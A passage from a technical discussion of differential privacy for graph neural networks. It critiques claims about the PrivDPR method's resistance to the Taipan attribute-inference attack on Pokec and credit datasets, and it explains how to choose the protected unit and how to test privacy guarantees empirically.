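| Pokec-z | 0.50 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Taipan did no better than guessing on Credit at any privacy budget, or on German at the smallest one, so their conclusion that PrivDPR "fails to effectively defend against Taipan" is too sweeping. They cite an F1 score of 0.795 on Credit at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ as evidence of leakage, but guessing the most common value for everyone would score about 0.83, based on the frequencies in that dataset.

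Their conclusion does hold for the two real social networks. On Pokec-z, the attack's average AUC fell by at most about 6 points, but one attribute remained badly exposed. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the AUC gap between the attributes the attack inferred best and worst was 34 points, so the AUC for the best was at least 0.86.

The role of the links is less clear. Song and Palanisamy suggest that PrivDPR mainly removes links, and that the remaining ones still carry enough information for the attack. But a graph made only by deleting real links could not satisfy the guarantee, because every remaining link would prove that two people are friends. Under a true node-level guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, U's links in the synthetic graph can hardly depend on who U's friends are. If U and a stranger have a 1 in 2,000 chance of a synthetic link, the chance for U and a real friend is at most about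 1 in 1,800. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the guarantee sets practically no limit on this chance.

If the attack relied on U's real friendships, its success should therefore rise sharply between these two budgets, unless the method adds far more noise than necessary at $\varepsilon = 10$. Its success barely changed on either Pokec network. The attack most likely used the features, which PrivDPR leaves unchanged, although features alone gave an AUC of only 0.59 for region on Pokec-n in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, which is evidence against this explanation. Alternatively, the software might have preserved more of the real links than the guarantee allows. Running Taipan on the same features with random links would help settle the question, but the paper reports no such test.

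### Choosing a protected unit and testing it

The choice of unit depends on what the platform wants to hide and from whom. An edge-level guarantee can hide a single revealing link, such as one to a spouse, but it is poorly suited to hiding an attribute because the protected unit doesn't include U's value. If U's own value went into training and U trusts the platform, the platform needs a node-level guarantee that covers features as well as links. If the friendships are already public, it can protect the features alone, which takes less noise. Local noise is for users who don't trust the platform. None of these choices protects against an adversary who infers U's value from friends who publish theirs.

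Anyone who reports a value of $\varepsilon$ should also state what the protected unit is, whether the guarantee covers replacing a user or only adding and removing one, and how many releases share the privacy budget. Without these details, $\varepsilon = 1$ could mean strong protection for U or almost none.

Engineers often check private training with membership inference. For ordinary tables, an attack that identifies training records with an advantage of 0.3 shows that $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 1.3 \approx 0.26$. Khosla shows that this reasoning does not always hold for GNNs trained inductively. If the platform trains on a random half of its users and drops links to the rest, a person with four friends keeps about two of them in training. The graph neighborhoods of people in the training data then differ from those of other people. An attack may detect this difference even if the model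 leaked nothing, so its success gives little information about $\varepsilon$.

The earlier test, which blanks the sensitive value for a random half of the targets, avoids that problem. A gap between the two halves larger than the guarantee allows would point to a fault in the software. The tester should then run the attack at several values of $\varepsilon$, including one so small that the output is almost pure noise, and compare each result with imputation. Any success that remains at the smallest $\varepsilon$ comes from something the noise does not cover, such as untreated features or friends' public profiles, so lowering $\varepsilon$ further will not remove it.
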